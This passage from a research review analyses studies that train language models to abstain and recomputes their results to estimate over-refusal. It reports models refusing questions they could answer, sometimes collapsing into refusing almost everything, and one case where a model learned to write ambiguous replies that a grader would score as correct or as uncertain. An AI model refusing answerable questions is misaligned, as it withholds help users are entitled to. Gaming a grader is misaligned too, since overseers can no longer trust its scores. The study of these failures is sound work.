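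The appendix describes a second way of training refusals, called "min-loss", which computes one loss for giving the right answer and one for expressing uncertainty, and counts only the smaller. On new ParaRel subjects, the 13B model trained this way was right on 60.4% of the questions it answered, against 76.1% for R-Tuning-R. But it answered more questions, so as shares of all questions it gave 33.7% correct and 22.1% wrong answers, against 23.0% correct and 7.2% wrong for R-Tuning-R. If a right answer is worth 1 and a refusal 0, min-loss scores higher when the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.7.

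### Two explanations of over-refusal

Zhu, Ma and colleagues propose two causes of false abstentions and a method, CRaFT, to reduce them. They cite Cheng and colleagues' results as a fall in accuracy from 45.05% to 28.57%.

The researchers call the first one "static conflict". A model represents each question numerically, and similar questions have similar representations. Suppose the model can correctly name the capital of one small country but not that of its neighbor. Ordinary refusal tuning trains it to answer the first question and refuse the second, but because their representations are almost the same, it may end up refusing both. To measure this, the researchers took each question labeled "I don't know", found the most similar question with an answer label, and counted how often the similarity exceeded 0.97. Such pairs were common in several combinations of model and dataset.

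Dynamic conflict, their other cause, arises because fine-tuning changes what the model can answer. A question the model gets wrong at first may become answerable partway through training, but its label is still a refusal. To look for such questions, they briefly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 questions it already answered reliably, a step they call "rehearsal", and then tested it again. On MMLU, the probability of the right option rose for 69% of the questions where it had been below one half.

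That 69% overstates the problem because it counts any rise in accuracy, even on a question that went from 10% to 12%, which the model still can't answer. The effect was also much weaker on TriviaQA, where the same amount of rehearsal improved only 12% of the questions that the model had got right less than half the time. The result for R-Tuning-R on ParaRel is better evidence for dynamic conflict, because plain fine-tuning made many more questions answerable there.

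CRaFT builds its training data in four steps.

1. Measure how often the model answers each question correctly, and how certain it is. For open questions, certainty is the average similarity between ten sampled answers.
2. Run the rehearsal and measure correctness again.
3. Among questions below the correctness threshold, discard those that improved during the rehearsal.
4. Keep the known questions with the most certain answers, and give the "I don't know" label to the unknown questions with the least certain ones.

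CRaFT's filter removes questions near the boundary, so the remaining labels conflict less. The model must still answer or refuse such questions when users ask them, but its training data doesn't cover them. It also doesn't learn to refuse questions that it gets confidently wrong, because CRaFT gives the "I don't know" label to the model's least certain errors.

The researchers also argue mathematically for using certainty, claiming that it changes smoothly when a question's representation changes slightly, whereas correctness can jump. But on multiple-choice questions they measure correctness by the probability of the right option, which also changes smoothly, and they derive its gradient. The practical case for the filter therefore has to rest on the test results.

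### Plain fine-tuning as a control

Zhu, Ma and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 10,000 TriviaQA questions. In every form of refusal tuning, four out of five training examples had "I don't know" as the target. The table shows Llama-3-8B's results on the TriviaQA test. The refusal shares and the limits in the last two columns are calculated.

| Model | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Refused (%) | Lowest possible false-abstention rate | Highest possible rate |
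|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 66.8 | 33.2 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt only | 53.9 | 20.8 | 25.3 | 0% | 37.9% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 55.0 | 38.1 | 6.9 | 0% | 10.3% |
| Correctness-based refusal tuning | 45.4 | 13.2 | 41.4 | 12.3% | 62.0% |
| CRaFT | 43.5 | 10.9 | 45.6 | 18.6% | 68.3% |

The lower limit assumes that the untrained model knew every question the tuned model still answers. CRaFT's model answers 54.4% of the test, and the untrained model knew 66.8%, so the tuned model must refuse known questions that make up at least 12.4% of the test, or 18.6% of all the questions the untrained model knew. The upper limit assumes that every refusal falls on a known question. Neither extreme is likely, but both are consistent with the published totals.

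The plainly tuned model, which was trained on reference answers and no refusals, helps narrow this range. Its accuracy still fell by 11.8 points. It refused only 6.9% of the test questions, so on at least 4.9% of them its answer went from right to wrong. CRaFT's model lost 23.3 points, about twice as many as the plainly tuned model.

If tuning damages the refusal-trained models as much as the control, refusals account only for their drop below 55.0%. The correctness-based model then refuses about 17% of the questions it would otherwise get right, and CRaFT's model about 21%. If tuning does no such damage and refusals account for the whole fall from 66.8%, the estimates are 32% and 35%. Both pairs of estimates are likely too low, because the calculation counts only net losses. A question that the model newly gets right cancels out one that it newly refuses, as happened with the 7B model on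 ParaRel.

The higher pair may be closer to the truth, because the control trained on 10,000 randomly chosen reference answers, including many that it didn't know. The refusal-tuned models trained on about 2,000, all of which they knew. In Yang and colleagues' study, training on unfamiliar reference answers harmed accuracy on easy questions much more than training on refusals did.

The control, which was trained without refusal targets, also refused questions, since its test prompt invited the model to say "I don't know". It refused 30.5% of the Natural Questions test, and its accuracy there was 21.0%, down from 40.3% for the untrained model. Accuracy was 17.2% after correctness-based tuning and 19.0% with CRaFT. Most of the accuracy loss on this test therefore occurs without refusal targets, but refusals probably account for some of the control's loss.

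The order of training can also affect how much general capability a model loses. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes models trained to refuse both unsafe requests and questions beyond their knowledge, using CRaFT for the latter. Training on safety before knowledge substantially reduced general capability and the share of correct answers, while the reverse order preserved both.

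On any of these estimates, CRaFT doesn't reduce false abstentions on TriviaQA. Its accuracy is 1.9 points lower than that of correctness-based tuning, and its refusal rate is 4.2 points higher. The results for Llama-2-7B are similar. Its accuracy was 54.0% before tuning, 48.6% after plain fine-tuning, 41.3% after correctness-based tuning and 38.5% after CRaFT. CRaFT does produce fewer wrong answers, and the researchers base their case for it on a score that rewards this.

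### The Truthful Helpfulness Score

Zhu, Ma and colleagues define the score geometrically. They plot each model as a point, with its share of correct answers on one axis and its share of wrong answers on the other, and compare the area of a triangle formed by the origin, the untrained model and the tuned model with the largest possible area. The geometry reduces to a subtraction:

score = correct after − wrong after × (correct before / wrong before)

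Before refusal training, Llama-3-8B answers 66.8% of MMLU questions correctly and 33.1% incorrectly, so each wrong answer loses 2.02 times as many points as a right answer gains.

Correctness-based tuning: 63.9 − 21.6 × 2.02 = 20.3

CRaFT: 53.3 − 9.6 × 2.02 = 33.9

The published scores are 20.4 and 34.0, and small differences from them come from rounding. CRaFT lowered correct answers by 10.6 points and wrong answers by 12.0 points. With a weight of 2.02 on each error, the avoided errors add 24.2 points to the score, for a net gain of 13.6.

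A model that refuses questions at random loses right and wrong answers in proportion and scores 0, so a positive score means that refusals fall on wrong answers more often than they would by chance. On every test, answering a question raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above the untrained model's average accuracy. For Llama-3-8B on MMLU, each wrong answer carries a penalty of 2.02, which puts this threshold at 67%, so refusing a question that the model would get right 60% of the time improves the score. On Natural Questions, where the untrained model is right 40.3% of the time, refusing a question with the same 60% chance lowers the score.

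This makes the score a poor guide to over-refusal. The estimated false-abstention rate in the table below assumes that refusals caused all the lost accuracy on MMLU. Plain fine-tuning raised MMLU accuracy from 66.8% to 69.5%, so general damage from fine-tuning probably explains little of the loss. The estimates are therefore more likely too low than too high.

| Method, Llama-3-8B on MMLU | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Refused (%) | Score | Estimated false-abstention rate | Estimated d′ |
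|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 50.0 | 17.0 | 33.0 | 15.6 | 25% | 0.6 |
| Correctness-based tuning | 63.9 | 21.6 | 14.5 | 20.4 | 4% | 1.3 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 | 9.6 | 37.1 | 34.0 | 20% | 1.4 |

The score rises from 20.4 to 34.0 while the estimated false-abstention rate rises from 4% to 20%. The two models separate known from unknown questions about equally well. CRaFT's model scores higher because it refuses far more often and the score penalizes wrong answers heavily. Some users may prefer this trade-off, although it doesn't reduce over-refusal.

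Zhu, Ma and colleagues argue for the score because studies that report several measures leave readers to decide which model is best, and some single measures rank models oddly. They wanted one number that covers both honesty and helpfulness and has no weights for researchers to choose. The score does use the ratio of right to wrong answers before training as a weight, but that ratio is measured from the untrained model. They support the argument with invented models, each tuned from one that got 50 of 100 questions right and 50 wrong.

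| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong | 20 | 15 |
| Refused | 50 | 55 |
| Originally correct questions refused | 10 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Yang and colleagues' honesty score | 80.0% | 79.4% |
| Truthful Helpfulness Score | 10 | 15 |

Model 2 gives as many right answers as Model 1 and fewer wrong ones, so the researchers rank it higher, although the honesty score puts it slightly lower. The researchers' ranking is right for someone choosing between two finished systems. But Model 2 refuses 30% of the questions that the original model knew, compared with 20% for Model 1. It matches Model 1's total of right answers only because it also learned to answer five questions that the original model got wrong. The example justifies the researchers' score as a measure of overall quality, but also shows that the score can rise along with the false-abstention rate.

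They also object that the truthful rate relies on what the model knew before tuning, which tuning may have changed. If the model learned an answer during tuning, refusing the question would still count as correct. The objection is sound, and it applies equally to false-abstention rates based on what the model knew before tuning. The Truthful Helpfulness Score avoids this problem because it does not identify which questions the model knows.

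The plainly tuned Llama-3-8B scored −21.8 on TriviaQA while refusing only 6.9% of the questions. Its score is negative because it gave fewer right answers and more wrong ones, so it is harder to accept their claim that a score below zero indicates severe over-refusal.

One of the paper's ablations, tests that remove part of the method, suggests the same. A version of CRaFT that used certainty but skipped the rehearsal refused 32.9% of TriviaQA questions and answered 49.1% correctly, compared with 41.4% and 45.4% for correctness-based tuning, so it probably had fewer false abstentions. Its score was lower, 12.8 against 18.8, because it also made more errors.

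### GRAIT and the effect of the training recipe

In *GRAIT*, a follow-up with the same lead author, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) try to choose training examples by their effect on the model. An example's gradient is the direction in which training on it would move the model's weights, so examples with similar gradients have similar effects.

GRAIT keeps the "I don't know" examples whose gradients best match the average for all such examples, since these should teach refusal most efficiently. It then gives more weight to those that push the model toward refusing unknown questions without also pushing it toward refusing known ones. For the answer examples, it uses the questions the model answers most reliably.

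After GRAIT training, Llama-3-8B answered 50.4% of MMLU questions correctly and 6.9% wrongly, for a Truthful Helpfulness Score of 36.4. It refused the other 42.7%, a higher share than CRaFT's model did, and it refused at least 14% of the questions it knew. The estimation method used for the MMLU table gives a false-abstention rate of about 25% and a d′ of 1.5, so the model may be slightly better than CRaFT's at telling known questions from unknown ones, but it withholds more right answers.

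Zhu, Jiang and colleagues don't count refusals of known questions. They judge over-refusal from accuracy and the Truthful Helpfulness Score, so they can't show directly that their method, GRAIT, reduces it. Their best evidence comes from testing GRAIT with and without the weights designed to prevent over-refusal. The share of correct answers was higher with the weights in all eight combinations of model and test, by 0.3 to 1.7 points. On TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B gave 55.3% correct answers with the weights and 54.3% without, and 18.3% wrong answers both times. The weights therefore seem to recover correct answers on only about one question in a hundred, with almost no increase in wrong answers.

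The researchers suggest that the gain is small because the training examples that best teach a model to refuse unknown questions are mostly the ones that also make it refuse known ones. Across training examples, the two effects have a correlation of 0.886. The researchers conclude that tuning can reduce over-refusal but not eliminate it.

The choice of answer examples mattered much more. When GRAIT used the known questions that Llama-3-8B answered most reliably, the tuned model got 50.4% of MMLU right and 6.9% wrong, and refused 42.7%. With randomly chosen known questions, it got 61.4% right and 20.5% wrong, and refused 18.1%. With the known questions it had answered least reliably, it got 64.0% right and 25.3% wrong, and refused 10.7%. A model whose answer examples include only its surest answers seems to learn to refuse questions it is moderately sure about.

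The training procedure can matter as much as the choice of examples. The CRaFT study's TriviaQA runs adjusted all of the model's weights, while the GRAIT study repeated the older methods with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and takes less compute. The table gives the share of TriviaQA questions that each tuned model refused.

| Method | Llama-2-7B, all weights | Llama-2-7B, LoRA | Llama-3-8B, all weights | Llama-3-8B, LoRA |
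|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 6.9% | 0% | 6.9% | 0% |
| Correctness-based tuning | 40.4% | 11.9% | 41.4% | 15.1% |
| CRaFT | 48.6% | 24.1% | 45.6% | 14.5% |
| GRAIT | not tested | 38.0% | not tested | 26.4% |

Switching to LoRA cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B under CRaFT by two thirds. Its correct answers rose from 43.5% to 57.8% and its wrong answers from 10.9% to 27.7%. No difference between filters in the CRaFT paper's TriviaQA results is nearly as large. The LoRA results also can't show that CRaFT reduces false abstentions. Compared with correctness-based tuning, it gave 1.2 points more correct answers on Llama-3-8B but 4.4 points fewer on Llama-2-7B.

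A model can score below zero without refusing any questions. In the GRAIT study's plain fine-tuning on TriviaQA with LoRA, Llama-3-8B answered every question, 60.0% of them correctly, and scored −19.0.

### The missing measurement

Total rates would be much more informative if studies also reported how often the model could have answered the questions it refused. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* describes a simple way to measure this. The model first takes a test on which it may decline to answer, and a new prompt then forces it to answer the questions it refused. The share of these forced answers that are correct shows how often its refusals withheld a correct answer.

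A second pass that forces an answer may not work on a model that has learned to say "I don't know" whatever the prompt. Researchers can instead use the model's answers from before its refusal training, as Zhang and colleagues did for the questions that their tuned model chose to answer. The CRaFT and GRAIT studies had already run their original models on every test question, so checking which of the refused questions those models had answered correctly would have given the false-abstention rate without further runs.

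## Reinforcement learning with a reward for abstaining

Refusal-aware tuning and DPO both need labels marking the questions that a model should refuse, and these labels go out of date as training changes the model. Since 2025 several research groups have instead used reinforcement learning with a three-way reward, which scores each reply directly as a correct answer, an abstention or a wrong answer, most often with values of +1, 0 and −1. The older two-way reward treats an abstention as a wrong answer, so guessing never scores lower than abstaining.

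### The threshold behind a three-way reward

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p. Its average reward for answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

and its reward for abstaining is 0. As Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, point out, abstaining therefore pays better whenever p is below one half. Other rewards move the threshold. If a wrong answer costs λ instead of 1, the threshold is λ / (1 + λ), and if an abstention earns a while a wrong answer still costs 1, it is (1 + a) / 2.

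Answering a question that the model gets right 40% of the time earns −0.2 on average, so a model that maximizes its reward refuses the question. Under the ten-in-ten rule, this refusal would almost never count as a false abstention. It would count 40% of the time if a question is considered known when a single reply sampled before training was right, and 99.4% of the time under the one-in-ten rule.

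The same thing happens over a whole test. Imagine a model that knows its own chances exactly and refuses whenever they are below one half, and a test on which those chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The model makes no mistakes by the standard of its reward, but it has these false-abstention rates:

| A question is known if | Known questions | False-abstention rate |
|---|---|---|
| all ten sampled answers were correct | 9.1% | 0.05% |
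| one sampled reply was correct | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| at least one of ten sampled answers was correct | 90.9% | 45.0% |

Real models are usually either very likely to answer a question correctly or very likely to get it wrong, so the last two rates would be lower in practice. Still, a false-abstention rate above zero after this kind of training isn't by itself evidence that the model misestimates its chance of answering correctly.

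Most of the studies below train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question the model writes a group of replies, often eight. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training favors or discourages the reply. If a group has two right answers, three wrong ones and three abstentions, the average reward is −0.125, and the advantages are 1.44 for the right answers, 0.16 for the abstentions and −1.12 for the wrong answers. With three right answers and two wrong ones, the abstentions would get −0.16. Training therefore favors abstaining only when fewer than half of the attempted answers in the group are right, which is the same one-half threshold as before.

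### TruthRL

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO and the +1, 0, −1 reward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions that come with web pages. The trained models then answered questions from CRAG, Natural Questions, and two benchmarks that require combining several facts, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. They took each test with and without retrieved documents, and the prompt asked them to reason step by step and to reply "I don't know" if uncertain. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, graded the answers.

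Each cell in the table gives the percentages of questions answered correctly, refused and answered wrongly, averaged over the four tests. The refusal percentage is calculated from the other two. "Supervised" means fine-tuning on reference answers with no refusals. The two-way reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else.

| Method | Llama, no documents | Llama, documents | Qwen, no documents | Qwen, documents |
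|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 32.1 / 14.8 / 53.1 | 37.7 / 8.2 / 54.1 | 22.7 / 15.9 / 61.4 | 38.6 / 14.9 / 46.5 |
| Supervised | 24.8 / 0 / 75.2 | 41.1 / 0 / 58.9 | 21.3 / 0 / 78.7 | 40.9 / 0 / 59.1 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 / 46.6 / 33.5 | 40.1 / 11.1 / 48.8 | 9.8 / 78.9 / 11.3 | 37.7 / 26.7 / 35.6 |
| DPO | not reported | 41.0 / 7.9 / 51.1 | not reported | not reported |
| Two-way reward | 36.7 / 0 / 63.3 | 52.2 / 0.1 / 47.7 | 28.6 / 0.8 / 70.6 | 47.9 / 2.0 / 50.1 |
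| Three-way reward (TruthRL) | 31.0 / 48.5 / 20.5 | 44.4 / 36.8 / 18.8 | 18.6 / 68.5 / 12.9 | 37.6 / 47.8 / 14.6 |

The three-way reward cut wrong answers by more than half in every column, and in three of the four columns it lowered correct answers by at most 1.1 points compared with the prompt alone. Qwen without documents lost 4.1 points, or at least 18% of the answers it had been getting right. Wei and colleagues rank models by correct answers minus wrong answers, so a model that refuses everything scores 0. Without documents, TruthRL was the only method with a positive average score for either model.

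The supervised and DPO baselines are weaker than they might have been. For R-Tuning and DPO, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers per training question and marked the question as beyond the model's knowledge only if all of them were wrong. A question that the model gets right one time in a hundred has a 92% chance of not being marked. In DPO, the unmarked questions produced pairs of a right and a wrong answer, neither of which was a refusal. So DPO did little to teach refusal, unlike in Cheng and colleagues' study, and its model refused only 7.9% of questions. When Wei and colleagues repeated DPO with fresh pairs, the model from the third round got 44.3% of questions right, the same as TruthRL, but 31.7% wrong. A fourth round undid much of the gain.

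After R-Tuning without documents, Llama refused 46.6% of questions but was right on only 37% of those it answered, about the same as before training. This may be partly because the training targets were short reference answers without reasoning. On the GSM8K math problems, plain supervised tuning cut Llama's accuracy from 83.0% to 16.3%, and the R-Tuning model refused 91.3% of the problems.

### What the totals imply about known questions

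Wei and colleagues don't report whether the model had answered the refused questions correctly before training, so the false-abstention rate can only be inferred from totals, which are enough on GSM8K. The untrained model solved 83.0% of the problems and the R-Tuning model attempted 8.8%, so R-Tuning refused at least 89% of the problems the untrained model had solved. TruthRL refused only 2.7% of all problems, so its false-abstention rate is at most 3.3%. It also solved 84.6% of the problems, slightly more than the untrained model.

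On the factual tests, the same bounds are too wide to be useful. The two-way model is a better comparison, because it had the same training without any reason to abstain. TruthRL gave 15% fewer right answers than the two-way model for Llama, with or without documents. For Qwen it gave 22% fewer with documents and 35% fewer without. These are net losses, so TruthRL refused or got wrong at least these shares of the two-way model's right answers. Where the comparison with the prompt alone shows no loss, there is therefore often a loss that better answering has offset, as in the R-Tuning study.

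On CRAG with documents, accuracy rose after TruthRL training for four of the five models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, but fell for Qwen2.5-3B from 45.1% to 38.1%. For this comparison, the paper tabulates only the combined score and the error rate, and Qwen2.5-3B improved considerably on both.

Wei and colleagues conclude that TruthRL makes models abstain only when they don't know the answer. Their main evidence is that TruthRL refused 84.5% of a set of hard CRAG questions, which almost no method answered correctly, and got the rest wrong. But hardly any refusal on such a set can be false, so the result supports only the claim that the model refuses when it should.

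Their experiment with different abstention rewards is more informative about known questions. It used Llama on CRAG with documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct (%) | Refused (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 15.4 | 26.9 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 24.0 | 19.4 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 33.7 | 15.8 |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 increased refusals by 8.6 points and reduced right answers by only 1.1 points. Raising it further to +0.5 increased refusals by 9.7 points and reduced right answers by 6.1 points, so about 63% of the extra refusals replaced a right answer. This is about what would be expected from the thresholds, since the extra refusals should fall on questions the model has a 50% to 75% chance of answering correctly. The three models come from separate training runs and the changes are net, but the pattern suggests that the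 trained model can estimate its chances of success fairly well. It also shows that the choice of reward largely determines how many questions the model refuses when it can answer them.

The model's judgment was worse on questions unlike its training data. On MuSiQue without documents, the Llama version got 8.2% of questions right and 16.0% wrong, so it would have received more reward by refusing every question.

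### Collapse into constant abstention

Some training runs produce a model that refuses almost every question. This happened with TruthRL when Wei and colleagues graded answers with a simple rule instead of a model. The trained model refused 96.4% of CRAG questions and got none right. Since the untrained model had answered 48.8% correctly, at least 93% of those questions must have become refusals. The rule checks wording, so it probably marked many right answers as wrong, which would push the apparent chance of success below one half.

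In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar collapse with a model as the grader. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions with the +1, 0, −1 reward. In their pilot study, abstention rose quickly at first while the share of right answers fell. When they trained with 64 questions per step, the model soon refused every question. Every reply then earned 0, so all the advantages were zero and the model could learn nothing more. They call this the abstention trap.

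They traced it to the makeup of the groups. They sampled eight replies per question from Llama and Qwen on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and looked at the groups that mixed abstentions with other replies. Most of these groups contained only wrong answers and abstentions. In such a group, an abstention has a positive advantage whenever its reward is higher than a wrong answer's.

Llama's low starting accuracy made the collapse more likely. Before training, the model got 38.7% of Natural Questions right and 55.3% wrong, an average reward of −0.17 per question, so refusing everything was an immediate improvement. When rewarded only for right answers, the same model reached 56.3% accuracy, at which point answering everything would earn +0.13 per question under the reward for abstaining. The run that collapsed never reached that accuracy.

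### Why a model stops answering questions it knows

The reward gives a model no reason to refuse questions that it nearly always gets right. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, explain how it can happen anyway. Their mathematical model treats each reply as a choice between answering and refusing. They prove that training drifts toward refusing everything under a set of explicit conditions, of which three are essential:

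- Answering every training question would lose points on average. With the +1, 0, −1 reward, this means that the model would get fewer than half of them right.
- The questions share the part of the model that decides whether to answer, and that part can respond only within limits. Pressure to refuse hard questions then also lowers the chance of answering easy ones. A model with a separate setting for each question would not collapse.
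- Abstaining is one of the replies that the model can produce during training.

Che and colleagues show that the penalty trainers usually add for moving too far from the original model (the KL anchor) doesn't stop the drift toward constant refusal. In their mathematical model, the pull from the reward and the pull from the anchor are both multiplied by the probability of answering times the probability of refusing. This factor is 0.25 when the language model answers half the time and 0.0099 when it answers one time in a hundred. As the language model approaches constant refusal, the anchor's pull back toward answering fades along with the reward's pull toward refusing. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero toward zero, so a chart of it looks like progress.

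They also find that when seven of eight replies abstain, GRPO's rescaling gives the one answer an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, no matter how large the penalty for a wrong answer is. If a designer sets the penalty at 4.5 so that the model answers only when it is more than 82% confident, the threshold in effect falls to 50% once answers become rare.

The paper's experiments measure false abstention question by question, which none of the other studies in this section do. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of TriviaQA and PopQA questions chosen so that answering everything would lose points. They restricted the first word of each reply to one that begins an answer or one that signals a refusal, so they could read the exact probability of answering from the model. They tracked this probability on 500 held-out questions that the model usually got right,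 and at several points they also forced the model to answer each question 256 times.

Before training, the model's median probability of answering these questions was 1.000. Within ten training steps, it fell to 0.008 or lower in all three repetitions. The model was still right 94% to 97% of the time when forced to answer. These are false abstentions by almost any definition, and they affected at least half of the 500 questions.

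A control run removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000 throughout. The penalties on questions the model didn't know had therefore caused it to refuse questions it did know. The experiments used a training method without GRPO's rescaling, so the rescaling can't have caused the collapse.

A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version of the model also collapsed to near-constant refusal within ten steps, stayed there for about 6,000 steps, and then recovered. By the end the median probability of answering was 1.0 again, but the mean was 0.65, so the model would still refuse about a third of the time on questions it knew. Even before training, this model answered only 51% of its answerable questions when it had the option to refuse, compared with 91% without it.

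### How this fits with TruthRL

Che and colleagues think their result is consistent with the success of TruthRL. They note that TruthRL's penalty is already 1, so GRPO's rescaling doesn't change its threshold. Collapse also requires training questions on which answering everything loses reward overall, and they think curated questions or questions with documents may not meet this condition. Finally, they note that reward would also rise over a normal training run if the model were slowly collapsing.

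Wei and colleagues' figures support the argument about training questions, but only for the runs with documents. On CRAG with documents, the two-way models, which answer nearly everything, got 60.3% right (Llama) and 53.7% right (Qwen), so a model gains reward by answering everything. Without documents they got 42.8% and 35.3%, which meets the condition for collapse, assuming the test questions resemble the training ones. The TruthRL models still answered 55% and 34% of CRAG questions without documents, so some other condition must have failed, or the training may have been too short. Che and colleagues leave open whether their proof covers an ordinary language model, which has no fixed point at which it decides whether to answer, and their experiments didn't test refusals worded freely.

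Training questions probably often meet this condition. Che and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark of factual knowledge on which at least 33 of more than 36 leading models scored below zero with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. Newer models may do better, but teaching abstention requires hard questions, so trainers can easily end up with a mix on which answering scores worse on average than abstaining.

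### KARL

Gao and colleagues' own method, KARL, changes both the reward and the order of training. If at least one of the eight replies to a question is right, right answers earn +1, while wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1.

This lowers the threshold for answering. Answering earns +1 with probability p. When the seven other replies all attempt the question, abstaining earns +1 only if all seven fail, which has probability (1 − p)^7. The two probabilities are equal when p is about 20%, so KARL rewards a model for answering the question that it gets right 40% of the time. The threshold rises as the model abstains more, because fewer attempts are less likely to include a right answer. It is 32% with three other attempts and 50% with one.

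To avoid the trap, KARL begins with a stage in which half of the training questions use a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for everything else. For these questions, a group of responses with only wrong answers and abstentions has no effect on the model. In the next stage, all the questions use KARL's own reward.

The table gives the percentages of questions answered correctly, refused and answered wrongly. Training used only Natural Questions, without step-by-step reasoning. The three-way row is for Gao and colleagues' version of TruthRL's reward in this setting.

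| Method | Llama, Natural Questions | Llama, TriviaQA | Qwen, Natural Questions | Qwen, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 71.6 / 1.3 / 27.1 | 23.0 / 32.5 / 44.5 | 49.7 / 17.0 / 33.3 |
| Two-way reward | 56.3 / 0 / 43.7 | 76.8 / 0 / 23.2 | 37.0 / 0 / 63.0 | 64.2 / 0 / 35.8 |
| Three-way reward | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 61.4 / 32.3 / 6.3 | 11.9 / 83.0 / 5.1 | 39.2 / 52.2 / 8.6 |
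| KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 67.9 / 23.5 / 8.6 | 26.3 / 49.5 / 24.2 | 51.7 / 30.9 / 17.4 |

In every column, KARL gives more right answers than the three-way reward and refuses less. For Llama on Natural Questions, KARL gives 7.8 points more right answers and 5.2 points more wrong ones, so it is the better choice if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 1.5 times the reward for a right one. Qwen on Natural Questions is the exception to the general improvement. There, KARL gives 14.4 points more right answers but 19.1 points more wrong ones, so it would score lower than the three-way reward on the +1, 0, −1 scale.

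Gao and colleagues publish only totals, so false abstention again has to be inferred. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, Llama answered 55.8% correctly before training, while the three-way model attempted only 43.0%. The three-way model therefore refused at least 23% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. KARL attempted 67.2%, so its false abstention rate could be lower, but the totals aren't enough to confirm this.

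For Llama on Natural Questions, KARL gave 24% fewer right answers than the two-way model, and the three-way model gave 38% fewer. On TriviaQA, they gave 12% and 20% fewer. Gao and colleagues' claim that KARL reduces wrong answers while maintaining high accuracy is true relative to the untrained model, but training could have produced many more right answers.

KARL's gain seems to come mainly from the two-way rewards in the opening stage. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama with KARL's own reward alone, the model got 36.0% of Natural Questions right and refused 50.0%, close to the ordinary three-way result. When the opening stage used the two-way reward for every question, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because the later stage had no abstentions to reward. KARL also failed to teach abstention on training questions that the model already got right about 90% of the time.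 A group of eight replies to such a question nearly always includes a right answer, so abstaining nearly always loses a point.

Some of the refusals in the table also contain an answer. Gao and colleagues identified refusals by searching the replies for phrases such as "I don't know" before grading them. One of their examples, from the three-way model, gives a likely outcome and then adds that the model doesn't know the exact one. They used this strict rule because, when a language model sorted the replies into right, wrong and abstaining, the model being trained learned to write ambiguous replies that could pass as correct if they contained the answer and as uncertain if they didn't.

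### AWA-RL for search agents

A search agent looks up information over several steps before it answers, so a known question here is one it can answer with the help of its searches. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (*To Answer or to Abstain*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a search agent and tested it on HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, another set of questions that require several facts. Right answers earned a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0, so a fixed reward r for refusing should make the agent refuse when its chance of answering correctly is below r.

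When Zhang, Fan and colleagues trained the agent from scratch with a refusal reward of 0.05, it refused 99.9% of questions and got none right. The same training without the refusal reward gave 49.3% right answers, so the agent earned an average reward of 0.05 when it could have earned 0.49. The researchers think this happened because refusing is much easier than a multi-step search. GRPO's rescaling probably contributed. In a group with four refusals and four wrong answers, the refusals get an advantage of +1 and the wrong answers −1, whether refusing earns 0.05 or 0.5. An agent that hasn't yet learned to search will produce many groups with no right answers.

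Their method, AWA-RL, sets a separate refusal reward for each question. The researchers first estimate the chance p that an agent trained without abstention answers the question correctly. The reward for refusing is 1 − p^γ, where γ is a setting between 0 and 1 called the courage factor. This reward also drops when the agent refuses more often than expected in a batch of questions, and rises when it refuses less often. Without that adjustment, answering has the higher expected reward when p + p^γ is above 1. This means p must be above 50% when γ is 1, and above about 25% when γ is 0.2.

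The results below are averages over the three tests for an agent that first learned to search from 5,000 examples written by a stronger model. The figures for wrong answers are calculated.

| Refusal reward | Threshold | Correct (%) | Refused (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 55.2 | 1.2 | 43.6 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 20% | 48.8 | 23.9 | 27.3 |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 40% | 46.9 | 33.8 | 19.3 |
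| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 50% | 45.8 | 38.3 | 15.9 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 25% | 52.9 | 19.2 | 27.9 |

With γ at 0.2, AWA-RL lowered the share of wrong answers by 15.7 points and the share of right answers by 2.3 points. The fixed reward of 0.2 lowered wrong answers by about as much, but it lowered right answers by 6.4 points. Adjusting the reward to each question therefore seems to help the agent choose which questions to refuse. AWA-RL also avoided collapse when the agent was trained from scratch. With γ again at 0.2, that agent answered 45.9% of questions correctly and refused 24.6%.

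Like KARL's, these results are totals. They imply that AWA-RL lost at least 4% of the right answers that the agent without a refusal reward gave, and refused at most 35% of the questions that agent could answer.

### TIAR

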